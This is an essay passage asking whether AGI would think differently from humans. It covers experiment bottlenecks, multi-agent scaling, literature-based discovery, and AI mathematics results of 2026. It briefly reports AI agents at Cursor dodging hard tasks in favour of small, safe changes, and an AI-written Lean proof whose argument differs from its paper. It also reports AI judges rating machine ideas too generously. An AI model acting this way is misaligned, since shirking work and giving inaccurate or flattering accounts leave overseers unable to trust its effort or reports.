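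On a stronger version of the account, nothing else is possible. Any mind has to cope with scarce resources, missing information and conflicting demands, and there are supposedly only eight basic ways to do so, such as moving resources around or reinterpreting the information. More computing power would make a machine better at all eight without adding a ninth. But the list might be incomplete. Defenders reply that they can't imagine a ninth way, but we would expect that whether or not one existed. They also argue that if a machine couldn't explain a result to a patient human, the result wouldn't count as intelligent. This rules out, by definition, any intelligence that humans couldn't understand. But if a machine reliably cured people by a method it couldn't explain, the cures would be real even if the definition didn't count them as intelligent.

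The more modest version is harder to dismiss. The usual reply is that a large enough difference in quantity has the same effects as a difference in kind. Weather forecasting is an example. During the First World War, the mathematician Lewis Fry Richardson worked out by hand how the weather in one part of Europe should change over six hours. It took him about six weeks, and the answer was badly wrong. Even a correct answer would have been useless as a forecast, because the weather had already happened. Computers later did the same kind of arithmetic fast enough to finish before the weather arrived, which gave people a new ability. Genewein and colleagues make a similar point about AGI. They think it would be hard to deny that having millions or billions of human-level systems, each running orders of magnitude faster than today's, was a step change.

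Both sides can be right about this, because the equipment account is about how a machine thinks and the reply is about what it can do. They conflict over memory. In Cantlon and Piantadosi's example, a mind that can hold four letters at once can discover that ABAB repeats, but one that can hold only three never will. One could call holding four items the same operation as holding three, but if the capacity theory of human evolution is right, that standard makes us only better-equipped apes. The equipment account then no longer rules out a gap between AI and us as large as the one between apes and us.

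Speed, memory and copying might not help much, however. Genewein and colleagues discuss an "abstraction barrier", a hypothesis from their co-author Alexander Lerchner that systems trained mainly on human writing may be able to recombine our concepts but not form new ones from raw experience. A model trained on as much text as today's models, all of it from before Newton, would probably never arrive at general relativity, and running it faster might not change that. This is a serious doubt about current training methods, but it is less of a problem for machines that reason as people do, because humans got from the ideas of Newton's predecessors to relativity in under three centuries with only human-level minds and many experiments.

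### The part that cannot be sped up

Experiments take time, however fast anyone thinks. Suppose a project takes 100 days, with 90 spent thinking and 10 waiting for bacteria to grow. If machines do the thinking ten times faster, the project takes 19 days. At a hundred times faster it takes about 11 days, and at a million times faster it takes ten days and eight seconds. When a tenth of a project's time can't be shortened, the whole project can't run more than ten times faster.

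Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law:

speedup = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

Here *p* is the share of the work that can be sped up and *s* is how many times faster that share becomes. With *p* = 0.9 and *s* = 100, the overall speedup is about 9.2. With *p* = 0.5, it stays below 2 however large *s* is.

The law applies to a project whose steps are fixed, so there are two ways around it. If a researcher thought of a different experiment that took two days instead of ten, the maximum speedup would rise from ten times to fifty. With enough laboratories, fast machines could also run a thousand projects at once and finish them all in ten days, although no single project would finish sooner. So once thinking is fast, choosing better experiments helps more than thinking even faster.

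The economist Phil Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, gives the example of a factory that makes robots. No number of engineers could double its productivity in the next ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over. An accurate simulator would let them test many ideas at once, but somebody has to build it first. AI research has the same problem, since each stage of a training run has to wait for the one before. Researchers can't avoid these steps by trying every possible model, because a model with ten trillion connections has 2^(10 trillion) possible versions even if each connection can only be on or off.

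The writer Ramez Naam (2026) reports in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* that token use per researcher at OpenAI grew 124-fold, while the number of experiments per researcher grew only 1.6-fold. This suggests that most of the extra thinking didn't remove whatever was limiting the number of experiments. Progress may still have grown more than 1.6-fold, because the experiments may also have been larger or better chosen.

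### Why a thousand copies are not a thousand researchers

Copying a researcher may not double research output the way copying a factory doubles car production, because both copies may write the same paper. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to develop quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Niels Bohr, who disagreed about the theory.

Statistics shows how severe this can be. Suppose *N* copies each estimate some quantity, and the errors of any two copies have a correlation of *r*. Averaging their estimates is then as good as averaging

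*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*r*)

independent ones. If *r* is 0.2, ten copies are worth about 3.6 independent estimators and a thousand are worth 4.98. A billion copies are still worth less than five. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), named after a finding that people pull less hard on a rope when others are pulling too, offers a way to estimate from a small trial whether a team of AI agents will hit a hard ceiling like this. Trammell expects the problem to shrink eventually, because developers can alter a neural network much more easily than a brain and could deliberately make the copies think differently.

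Copies also have to coordinate, and the work of keeping everyone informed can grow much faster than the team. A team of 10 has 45 pairs of members, while a team of 1,000 has nearly 500,000. *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found that token use grew with the square of the number of agents, while performance rose at first and then fell.

In *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026) tested Amdahl's law on teams of one to five agents. Each team had to finish a programming project with twenty parts. In some projects nearly all the parts were independent, and in others most had to be done in a fixed order. Larger teams were faster on the independent parts and barely faster on the ordered ones, as the law predicts. When the experimenters assigned the parts in advance, the median team worked 1.36 times as fast as a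 single agent. When the agents divided up the work themselves, the median team was slower than a single agent, at 0.88 times its speed. These agents overwrote each other's files and started on parts that depended on unfinished ones. Their teams failed a median of 19 tests, compared with 4 for the teams with assigned work.

*Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) compared 260 combinations of models, tasks and team structures, and concluded that once a single agent is good enough at a task, adding more is unlikely to help. An earlier version of the study, *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), put that threshold at about 45% accuracy. It also reported that every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent on planning tasks with steps in a fixed order.

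These results are less discouraging than they look, because Kim and colleagues gave each team the same total computing power as the single agent, so messages between agents left less for the task. That is a fair way to compare uses of a fixed amount of computing power, but a company with a million times more could add copies without reducing the first one's share.

### Large teams in 2026

Much larger teams of agents have worked when given a suitable structure. Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* describes how Cursor, a company that makes programming tools, tried to find one. At first all the agents had equal status, and each had to lock a shared file before claiming a task. Twenty agents got about as much done as two or three, because they spent most of their time waiting for the lock. Replacing the locks reduced the waiting, but the agents then avoided hard tasks and made small,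 safe changes. Cursor eventually divided the agents into planners, which created tasks, and workers, which did them without considering the wider project. Hundreds of agents could then work together, and in about a week they wrote over a million lines of code for a web browser.

The AI company Anthropic used agents to write out a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) reports that early attempts failed because the agents lost track of each other's work. With a platform that recorded which statements still needed proofs, and some direction from a researcher, dozens of agents finished in 11 days. Later, 1,000 agents, one of them leading the rest, did it again in 28.7 hours with only general-purpose tools and a shared database.

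That is about nine times faster, but team size wasn't the only difference. The second team also used a newer model and started with a list of 60 statements to prove and 47 smaller results from the first attempt. It used only a third as many tokens, so its agents must also have worked more efficiently. Still, a thousand copies can evidently cooperate on a long project that divides well into parts.

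The largest published example is a team of about 10,000 agents at OpenAI, which proved that the standard equations for fluid flow can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that the proof took 88 hours, 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion tokens. Each agent writing just once to every other agent would have taken about 100 million messages, so they must have coordinated in a way that needed far fewer. OpenAI's staff helped by giving different groups different versions of the problem, encouraging them to try different approaches, and later using another AI tool to collect the best ideas and pass them on. According to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), the company put the cost in the millions of dollars.

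Nobody has shown that the problem needed 10,000 agents. Nearly 100 agents had already solved a related problem in about 50 hours, and the larger team started from their solution. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) reports that the company later released 372 more mathematical results, nearly all of them from a single agent given a single prompt. A better model may therefore have mattered more than a bigger team. Naam concludes that extra agents mainly add speed and do much less to make harder problems solvable. That is a reasonable reading of the evidence so far, but no laboratory has published the obvious experiment of giving the same model the same hard problem with 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 agents.

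Better coordination can also raise the number of agents at which adding more stops helping. *Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination* (2026) had agents search a shared store of messages instead of reading everything, so the amount each agent read didn't grow with the size of the team. Performance kept improving up to 128 agents. Trammell calls such inventions "parallelization technology", and he thinks the value of a huge population of AI researchers will depend on how quickly this technology improves.

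### Would better equipment be new in kind?

Of the three tests, reach is the easiest for these machines to pass. A token is about three-quarters of a word, so the fluid-flow project produced nearly 100 billion words. It would take more than 4,000 people, each writing 1,000 words a day for 60 years, to write that much. Most of it was presumably discarded, but a population of human-level machines that could work at this scale routinely would solve problems no human group could finish. Their advantage would be greatest when the work divides into parts and a computer can check the results. When the parts of a problem depend on each other too much to split up, more copies would help little, and the machines would have to rely on speed and working memory.

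Speed, memory and copying don't by themselves pass the test of comprehension. Anthropic reports that its first proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has about 13 million lines. Reading it would take about six years at five seconds a line and eight hours a day. But mathematicians already understand a 129-page proof of the same theorem, and the second team's version was only a seventh as long as the first. Volume would be a larger problem than length. If machines wrote a million good papers a day, a person could understand any one of them, but people would never read most of them. Nobody today understands all of science, but nearly every part of it has someone who understands it, and that might stop being true with so many papers.

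Copying makes the clearest difference to how machines learn. Each machine might think just as a person does, but copies can share what they have learned in a way that people can't. People have to describe or demonstrate what they know, and the learner has to work it out again. Copies can instead average the changes that learning makes to their connections, which lets them share even skills that none of them could put into words. What they learn this way might still be quite familiar to us.

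## How does finding connections in large bodies of data produce new knowledge?

A population of fast machines that shared what they learned could together draw on nearly everything in print, while any one scientist knows only a tiny part of it. On the recombination view, this would be AGI's main advantage, because it could make discoveries by combining published facts that nobody had considered together.

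Few writers state this view in full as a prediction about AGI. More often they make one of two narrower claims that support it. The first, about invention in general, is that new ideas come mainly from combining old ones. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), an economics paper, follows the economist Martin Weitzman in making this claim, and treats AI as a way to search the nearly infinite number of possible combinations.

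The other claim is about current models. Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, compare them to writing, print and markets, which let people use information that others have gathered. They think such models might reveal "unprecedented connections" between bodies of knowledge, including patterns that no individual could see. They limit their argument to large models, and see no reason in principle why another artificial system couldn't one day investigate the world as people do. According to Slashdot, Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, thinks AI only fills in the blanks between existing facts, which he calls "manifold filling".

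Together, the two claims make the strongest case for the recombination view. If most new ideas are combinations of old ones, and each scientist has read only a small fraction of the literature, many discoveries must already be in print in separate pieces. To find them, a machine would have to read everything and notice which pieces fit, but it wouldn't need a new way of thinking. People already do this on a small scale, so we could presumably understand whatever it found.

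### Fish oil and magnesium

Don Swanson, an information scientist with no medical training, showed in 1986 that such pieces exist. He called them "undiscovered public knowledge".

Swanson's first case was Raynaud's syndrome, in which blood vessels in the fingers and toes narrow too much in the cold, turning the skin white and numb. He compared the titles of papers on Raynaud's with the titles of papers on fish oil. According to *A systematic review on literature-based discovery workflow*, the first group reported that patients tended to have unusually viscous blood and platelets that clumped together too easily, and the second reported that a fatty acid in fish oil reduced both. *EpiphaNet* adds that patients' red blood cells were less flexible than normal and that fish oil made them more flexible. Nobody had connected fish oil with Raynaud's before Swanson proposed that it might help.

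The general method is to connect two sets of papers that nobody has read together. One set links A (fish oil) to B (changes in the blood), and the other links B to C (Raynaud's). *Conceptual biology, hypothesis discovery, and text mining* explains that Swanson looked for literatures that were "complementary but disjoint", meaning they had no articles in common. A researcher who already suspects a connection can start from both ends and look for the Bs in between. Someone who starts with only a disease has to list everything that papers on it mention, then search for other papers that mention those things but not the disease.

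The result is a hypothesis, not a proof. If viscous blood is an effect of Raynaud's rather than a cause, thinning the blood may not help the patient. The published links may also be wrong. If each link independently has an 80% chance of being true, the chance that every link is true is 64% for a chain of two and about 51% for a chain of three.

Researchers then have to test the hypothesis in a trial. According to *Supervised Learning Based Hypothesis Generation from Biomedical Literature*, medical experiments supported the fish oil hypothesis two years later. A small double-blind trial published in 1989 found that fish oil delayed attacks in patients with the primary form of Raynaud's, but didn't help patients whose Raynaud's came from another disease.

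Swanson's second well-known case, from 1988, connected magnesium with migraine through eleven separate links. For example, drugs that block calcium from entering cells prevent some migraines, and magnesium naturally does something similar. All eleven links suggested that magnesium might prevent migraines, but they did not settle whether it worked, and later trials gave mixed results. Two German trials in 1996 tested magnesium against a placebo. In one, with 81 patients, attacks became about 42% less frequent with magnesium and 16% with the placebo. In the other, with 69 patients, magnesium showed no benefit.

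### Half a trillion pairs

There are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs among *n* papers, so a million papers form about 500 billion pairs. Someone who spent one minute on each pair, without a break, would need about 950,000 years. If a discovery needs three papers, there are about 170 quadrillion combinations.

A computer can easily list the pairs, but choosing among them is much harder. Suppose that one pair in a million holds a real discovery, which would mean 500,000 discoveries still to be found in the literature. A program that recognises all of them, but wrongly accepts one in a thousand of the worthless pairs, will also produce 500 million false leads, or a thousand for every real one. To produce only one false lead per discovery, it would have to wrongly accept no more than one worthless pair in a million.

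Swanson's own discoveries show how hard it is to choose which connections to test. In *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships*, a program started from each disease and ranked everything indirectly connected to it in the literature by the number of shared links. Magnesium came 166th for migraine, and fish oil came 1,025th for Raynaud's. A more sophisticated statistical measure ranked both even lower. A laboratory that tested the candidates in order would have run more than a thousand experiments before it reached fish oil. Swanson did better partly because he already had both ends of the connection in mind.

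### What a language model adds

A program that counts words can record that "fish oil" and "blood viscosity" often appear together, but not that fish oil makes blood less viscous. It could therefore just as easily suggest a substance that thickened the blood of Raynaud's patients and made them worse. It would also miss a connection if one paper called the blood "viscous" and another called it "thick".

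A language model can store how two things are related. To predict the next word in a sentence about fish oil and viscosity, it has to learn whether fish oil raises or lowers viscosity. It also learns different names for the same thing, and conditions such as "only at high doses". A connection it proposes can therefore be a short argument instead of a pair of words that each appear near the same third word.

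The model can also rank candidates by more than the number of links, and discard connections that are true but useless, such as the fact that two diseases both involve blood. It can search for earlier trials, compare the dose that worked in a dish with the dose a patient could tolerate, and write out the best objection to its own proposal. If the model makes these judgements well, they would move fish oil up from 1,025th place.

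### Patel's question

By 2023, language models had been trained on far more text than Swanson could have read, but they didn't seem to be making discoveries like his. Dwarkesh Patel asked Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, why models that had memorised most of human knowledge hadn't made "a single new connection that has led to a discovery". Patel thought a moderately intelligent person who knew that much would notice that two things cause the same symptom and see a possible cure. The economist Tyler Cowen quipped at the time, "I think they have, we just haven't asked them." Marginal Revolution's *Dwarkesh’s Question* (2025) shows that Cowen was less sure by February 2025, when Patel reported that he still hadn't heard a good answer.

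Part of the answer is probably that a model can store two facts without comparing them. Pre-training rewards a model for predicting text, which it can do without working out what a paper on fish oil and a paper on Raynaud's together imply. When someone later asks about Raynaud's, the model mostly produces what people usually write about it. Something has to make it list possible links, follow each one into another field, and compare the results.

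Google's Co-Scientist was an attempt to supply that step, and much of its work is choosing among hypotheses. In *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2025) describe how the user states a research goal and one AI agent searches the literature and drafts hypotheses. A second agent criticises them as a peer reviewer would. A third runs a tournament, comparing hypotheses in pairs through simulated debates and giving them Elo ratings like those of chess players. Another agent revises the winners, partly by merging them and looking for analogies, and the cycle repeats.

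One of the first tests of Google's Co-Scientist came from José Penadés, a microbiologist at Imperial College London. His team had spent most of a decade working out how certain pieces of DNA that carry antibiotic resistance get into many different species of bacteria. The team's answer, still unpublished, was that the DNA picks up tails from different viruses and uses them to enter new hosts. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) reports that Co-Scientist returned five ranked explanations within two days, with the team's answer first. Penadés emailed Google to ask whether it had access to his computer, which it didn't.

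This was very close to a Swanson discovery. "Everything was already published, but in different bits," Penadés says in *Can Google's new research assistant AI give scientists 'superpowers'?* The same article suggests that the system may have succeeded because it overlooked an apparent restriction. The researchers had thought the DNA could take tails only from viruses infecting the same cell, but later discovered that it could also use loose tails from outside the cell.

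The test was easier than the original research in one respect, because the people who wrote the question already knew that it had a good answer. Still, none of the other AI systems Penadés tried found that answer, and some failed even when he gave them the paper that contained it. This suggests that the early models in Patel's question lacked a good way to search and choose among combinations of facts more than they lacked facts.

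### Testing the machine's suggestions

Drug repurposing, or finding new uses for existing drugs, suits this kind of search because the number of possibilities is large but finite. Gottweis and colleagues gave Co-Scientist a list of 2,300 approved drugs and 34 types of cancer, which makes 78,200 pairs. For acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer, they showed its 30 top-ranked suggestions to cancer specialists, who picked five to test on cells in a dish, and three of them worked. But there was already evidence for some of these drugs. One, binimetinib, had been tested in a clinical trial on patients with this leukaemia, where it did little by itself.

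The researchers then asked for candidates with no previous evidence of working against the disease. The specialists picked three from the list, and one of them, KIRA6, worked. It halved growth at a concentration of 10 nanomolar in one line of leukaemia cells, compared with 180 in a line of non-leukaemia cells. This 18-fold difference is promising because a useful drug has to harm the cancer at doses that spare other cells. But two of the other leukaemia lines required 870 and 1,750 nanomolar, which is more than it took to harm the non-leukaemia cells, so at best the drug might help some patients.

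One success in three is also hard to interpret without knowing how often an expert's own untested guesses would work. Guan, Cui and colleagues (2025) made a comparison of that kind for liver fibrosis (scarring of the liver) in *AI‐Assisted Drug Re‐Purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis*. They asked Co-Scientist for targets among the proteins that control which genes are active, and it suggested three. Gary Peltz, one of the researchers, reviewed the literature and chose two others. The team tested drugs against all five on small, lab-grown clumps of human liver tissue. Drugs for two of the AI's three targets reduced scarring without poisoning the cells, and drugs for Peltz's two targets did not.

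Two of the AI's three targets worked and neither of Peltz's two did, but this is too little evidence to tell whether machines choose better than people. If exactly two of the five targets were going to work and the AI had no special skill, there was still a 30% chance that both would be among its three picks. Guan and colleagues also tested three drugs against one of the AI's targets but only one against each of Peltz's, and Peltz is only one scientist. The study did find a plausible new use for vorinostat, an approved cancer drug, which is valuable in itself.

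Gottweis and colleagues also ran a blinded comparison, but only between AI systems. Experts ranked the output of four systems from best to worst on 11 research problems. Co-Scientist had the best average rank, 2.36, but a system ranked at random would average 2.5. The researchers also compared Co-Scientist with experts' best guesses on 15 problems, and it eventually scored higher, but the scores came from AI judges.

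### Can machines tell good ideas from bad ones?

The largest study of machine hypotheses gives a good reason not to rely on AI judges. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) took 121,640 recent papers in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science. They extracted the puzzle each paper addressed, removed the authors' hypotheses, and asked 26 language models to propose their own. They then invited each paper's authors to rate the models' hypotheses for novelty, feasibility and probability of being true, and to say how willing they would be to pursue them. This produced 25,139 usable sets of ratings.

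AI judges' ratings agreed only weakly with these experts', with no correlation above 0.35 on any of the qualities, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. The experts rated weak ideas harshly, but the AI judges rated almost everything in the upper middle of the scale. They also favoured ideas from machines. On a nine-point scale, one judge gave the models' hypotheses an average of 6.67 for novelty and the human authors' 4.36. A tournament with judges like these could easily promote the wrong ideas, though Co-Scientist's debates may make its judges better than ones that simply assign a score.

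The models were also bad at suggesting that something has no effect. Human authors proposed this in only 0.8% of papers, but every model did it much less often. In 90.6% of the cases where human authors proposed that an effect was absent, no model did. Bao and colleagues suspect that this comes partly from the scientific literature, because researchers are more likely to publish a connection than the lack of one. That is a serious problem for any method that connects published results, because the failed experiments that would rule out a connection are often missing.

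More encouragingly, the study found that hypotheses from reasoning models were as varied as the human authors', while those from older chat models were much alike. Bao and colleagues also trained a fairly small model on the experts' ratings. It predicted their preferences up to 27% better than the best existing judges, and agreed with experts more than experts agreed with each other. So a machine can learn scientific taste, at least in the sense of predicting what scientists will like. But the scientists cared more about whether an idea was probably true than whether it was new, so a machine trained on their preferences might pass over a distant connection like the one between fish oil and Raynaud's.

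Bao and colleagues didn't ask the authors to rate their own hypotheses, so their study doesn't show whose were better. A 2025 Stanford study did compare machine and human ideas, for research on language models. Chenglei Si, Tatsunori Hashimoto and Diyi Yang randomly assigned 43 researchers to carry out either an expert's idea or a machine's, and each spent over 100 hours on it. Reviewers who didn't know where the ideas came from then judged the finished projects. Before anyone carried out the ideas, reviewers had rated the machine's as more novel. Afterwards, the machine ideas' scores fell much further than the human ones, and the advantage disappeared. The models in that study are now old, but the results show why ratings of untested ideas can mislead.

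Google DeepMind concludes that AI has made conjectures easy to produce, while testing them remains slow and expensive. That makes choosing which ones to test even more important. A laboratory that can test ten ideas a year benefits from having ten thousand to choose from instead of a hundred only if the ten it tests are better.

Patel's question now has a partial answer. Machines have made connections that held up in a first laboratory test, though none has yet become a proven treatment. They have also made other kinds of discoveries. Anthropic's *LLMs Conjecture, Prove, and Challenge* (2026) describes how the OpenAI model GPT-5.2 conjectured a formula in particle physics, which another OpenAI model then proved. The formula covers collisions between gluons, the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, in a case where physicists had long assumed that the answer was zero. AI has gone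 much further in mathematics, where a computer can check a proof and no laboratory experiments are needed.

### What the recombination view denies

The cognitive scientist Margaret Boden distinguished three kinds of creativity. *Combinational* creativity puts familiar ideas together in a new way, as Swanson did. *Exploratory* creativity finds new things within an existing framework, such as a new opening within the rules of chess. *Transformational* creativity changes the framework, so that people can think of things that made no sense before. For example, mathematicians tried for two thousand years to derive Euclid's postulate about parallel lines from his other postulates. This was impossible, but the question was settled only when mathematicians accepted geometries in which the postulate is false.

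On the recombination view, machines would be extremely good at the first two kinds but would do little of the third. Gangloff (2026), in *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity*, defends a version of this view for current systems. When a program looks for a better way to multiply matrices, the problem statement has already fixed what counts as a possible answer, and the program searches among those possibilities. By contrast, before Alan Turing could prove anything about computation in 1936, he had to see that mathematics could describe a clerk following rules. Gangloff argues that more computing power lets a machine search a given space more thoroughly but never determines which space to search.

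Zahavy (2026) makes a similar argument about physics in *LLMs can't jump*. He says models are good at finding patterns in data and are rapidly mastering deduction, but can't invent the explanatory hypotheses that deduction starts from. His example is general relativity, which Einstein developed when very little data called for a new theory of gravity.

Gangloff presents the limit as a bet that would fail if a machine proposed a new category of object that later proved fruitful. Whether a category is fruitful might take years to judge. Gangloff suggests looking for short concepts that other people reuse to prove things they couldn't prove before, whereas the result of a search tends to be long and specific to one problem.

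Gangloff losing the bet wouldn't show that machines have a new kind of intelligence. Turing and Einstein were human, so a machine that changed frameworks as they did would only match the best human thinkers. Its success would refute the claim that machines only combine and explore, but not the broader claim that AGI would think as people do, only faster and with more knowledge.

### Were past breakthroughs recombinations too?

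Defenders of the recombination view can also deny that Boden's third kind is separate from the first. *The Variance Paradox* (2025) points out that Einstein described his own thinking as "combinatorial play", and that the economist Joseph Schumpeter attributed economic progress to "new combinations". General relativity fits this description quite well. People had known since Galileo that heavy and light objects fall at the same rate, and Bernhard Riemann had worked out the mathematics of curved spaces in 1854. Einstein's theory uses Riemann's mathematics to explain why the objects fall at the same rate.

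Some of Gangloff's own examples fit it too. In the 1950s, mathematicians couldn't tell whether certain random processes that looked different were really the same. Andrei Kolmogorov and Yakov Sinai made progress by borrowing entropy, a measure of disorder that physicists had developed to study heat. Gangloff counts this as a way of creating new concepts, but concedes that every new definition is built from existing ones at some level.

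If every breakthrough is a recombination, saying that machines only recombine doesn't set any limit on them. Every book is a recombination of letters. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10^80 possible strings of 20 words, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe. One of those strings states the central idea of general relativity, and nearly all the others are nonsense. Calling the right string a recombination doesn't explain how anyone could find it.

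The reply answers the objection that recombination could never produce a deep new idea. But it also weakens the recombination view's reason for expecting machines to stay close to human reasoning, because a much better way of choosing combinations might find ideas as far from ours as relativity is from Galileo's. Einstein's theory joined a few large ideas, and most of Swanson's links joined two sets of papers. A thousand ideas form about half a million pairs, which a research community could discuss over a few decades, but they form more than eight trillion groups of five. If some important truths appear only when five distant ideas are combined, people have probably missed nearly all of them, and a machine could find them by combining ideas, an operation we already know.

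## Did AI's mathematical results of 2026 go beyond search and recombination?

Mathematics is the clearest test of whether machines do more than combine known ideas, because mathematicians can check a proof conclusively and trace most of its ideas and techniques to earlier work. Many of the proofs that AI produced in 2026 are written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. A proof that passes this check is correct even if nobody has read it, as long as the theorem in the code is the intended one.

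### The Erdős problems

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed thousands of problems, many of them easy to state. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* describes how they became an informal test for AI after the mathematician Thomas Bloom collected them on a website. On Christmas Day 2025, two enthusiasts, Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, posted what they believed was the first solution by a language model working alone. A few hours later, another user pointed out that Erdős had solved the problem himself in 1977. In January 2026, a Google DeepMind team ran the company's Gemini model on 700 problems that the site listed as open, and found new solutions to four of them and forgotten solutions to nine more.

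Finding a forgotten paper is useful, and it is what one would expect from a machine whose main advantage is how much it has read. But it makes the other successes harder to judge, because a model might reproduce an old proof that nobody recognises. The First Proof project avoided this problem by collecting ten research problems whose contributors had solved them but never posted the solutions online, so the models couldn't have copied them. Four AI systems tried the problems. For seven of the ten, at least one system produced a solution that needed at most minor revisions, according to Fields Medallist Terence Tao's lecture *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026).

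Most early AI solutions to Erdős problems used standard techniques. One exception was problem 1196, which concerns sets of whole numbers, such as 2, 5, 9 and 21, in which no number divides another. As Castelvecchi (2026) reports in *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?*, people who had tried the problem before began by translating it into probability. GPT found a proof without doing so, though Tao noticed that the proof implicitly links numbers and probability. The mathematician Jared Duker Lichtman compared this to a chess opening that people had missed because of "human aesthetics and convention". The model needed no new concept to find the proof, because it did not share the experts' habit of translating the problem first.

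### Points one unit apart

In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. In a square grid with a spacing of 1, each point away from the edge has four others at that distance. With a spacing of 1/5 it has twelve, because a point three steps across and four up is also exactly one unit away (3² + 4² = 5²). Finer grids can do better, since some larger numbers are sums of two squares in many more ways. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better than these grids. More precisely, for any positive *c*, however small, the number of pairs should stay below *n*^(1+*c*) once *n* is large enough.

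On 20 May 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had found arrangements that exceed this limit. Most mathematicians had believed the conjecture. The model used algebraic number theory, which studies number systems larger than the whole numbers. Nobody had successfully applied it to this problem before, though in hindsight the two are related. The points of a square grid correspond to the numbers *a* + *bi*, where *a* and *b* are whole numbers and *i* is the square root of −1, and these numbers form one of the simplest systems that algebraic number theorists study.

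The Fields medallist Tim Gowers wrote that he would have recommended the paper to a leading journal "without any hesitation", according to Quanta Magazine. Other mathematicians substantially improved the result within weeks, and four of them used related techniques to disprove a version of another Erdős conjecture. So people could follow the idea well enough to apply it to another problem.

### The Jacobian conjecture and a verdict in August

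The Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939, is about maps that use polynomials to turn one list of numbers into another. For example, one such map turns (*x*, *y*) into (*x* + *y*², *y*), and another, (*x* − *y*², *y*), undoes it. The Jacobian determinant measures how much a map stretches or shrinks a tiny region around each point, and for the first map it equals 1 everywhere. According to the conjecture, any polynomial map whose determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere can be undone by a polynomial map. A map that meets this condition but sends two different points to the same place would refute the conjecture, because no map could undo it.

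By August 2026, AI had found a counterexample. Bruce Schneier, a security expert, and a co-author say in *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics—at Least Not Yet* (2026) that checking it was quick, and that the hard part was finding it among a huge number of possibilities. They think the AI combined a kind of intuition from its training with a very large computer search.

Schneier and his co-author sorted AI's results so far into two groups. Some were counterexamples to statements that people had been trying to prove, and others applied known techniques where no expert had known or thought to use them. They suspected that an algebraic number theorist who set out to refute the unit distance conjecture would probably have succeeded, but nobody with that expertise had a reason to try. They concluded that AI was very strong at searching and recombining but weak at building "any deep and sustained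 new theory". They expected this to change, and guessed that it would happen fairly soon.

That was a fair description of the results up to August. The larger results of the autumn are a harder test for it.

### Fluids that break down

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water flow. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a $1 million Millennium Prize for determining whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can break down, with the speed becoming infinite in a finite time. In September, OpenAI's team of 10,000 agents proved that this can happen if a suitable outside force pushes the fluid.

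The origin of the idea is easier to trace in a result that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University released at about the same time. They reached it with significant help from AI, and it covers several related equations, including those for a fluid without friction. Tao (2026) explained on Mastodon that Alpöge and Buckmaster extended an approach by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. This approach starts with a flow and adds a layer of small ripples. The larger movements stretch the ripples, which grow exponentially until they dominate the flow. These ripples then stretch a layer of even smaller ones in the same way. If the first stage took one second and each later stage took half as long as the one before, infinitely many stages would fit into two seconds.

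In November, Alpöge and Buckmaster proved that a Navier–Stokes flow can break down even without an outside force. Tao (2026) describes the strategy in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* as one of the routes experts had expected to work. A computer calculates a flow that almost repeats itself at smaller and smaller scales, and the proof shows that an exact solution lies close to it. For both results, people had already worked out the general strategy, and AI helped overcome difficulties that had stopped them.

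OpenAI's own proof is harder to trace because the argument in its Lean code doesn't correspond to the one in the accompanying paper, as Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) found in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*. When an AI translates a proof into Lean, it can produce a valid proof that uses a different argument. The theorem still holds, since the Lean proof doesn't depend on the paper, but someone who read only the paper might misunderstand how the AI proved it.

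### The Riemann hypothesis

Prime numbers become rarer as numbers get larger, and a standard formula estimates how many there are below any given number. Below a million, it gives 78,628, about 130 more than the true count of 78,498. Below a trillion, it is off by about 38,000 out of 37.6 billion. In 1859, Bernhard Riemann connected the pattern of the primes to what is now called the Riemann zeta function (Yates, 2026, *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*). His hypothesis about where that function can equal zero is equivalent to the claim that the formula's error never grows much faster than the square root of the number. That square root is 1,000 for a million and a million for a trillion.

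On 20 November 2026, Alpöge released a proof he had found with Claude, Anthropic's model. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, with no readable paper. Williams (2026) writes in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that this is probably more Lean than humans have ever written.

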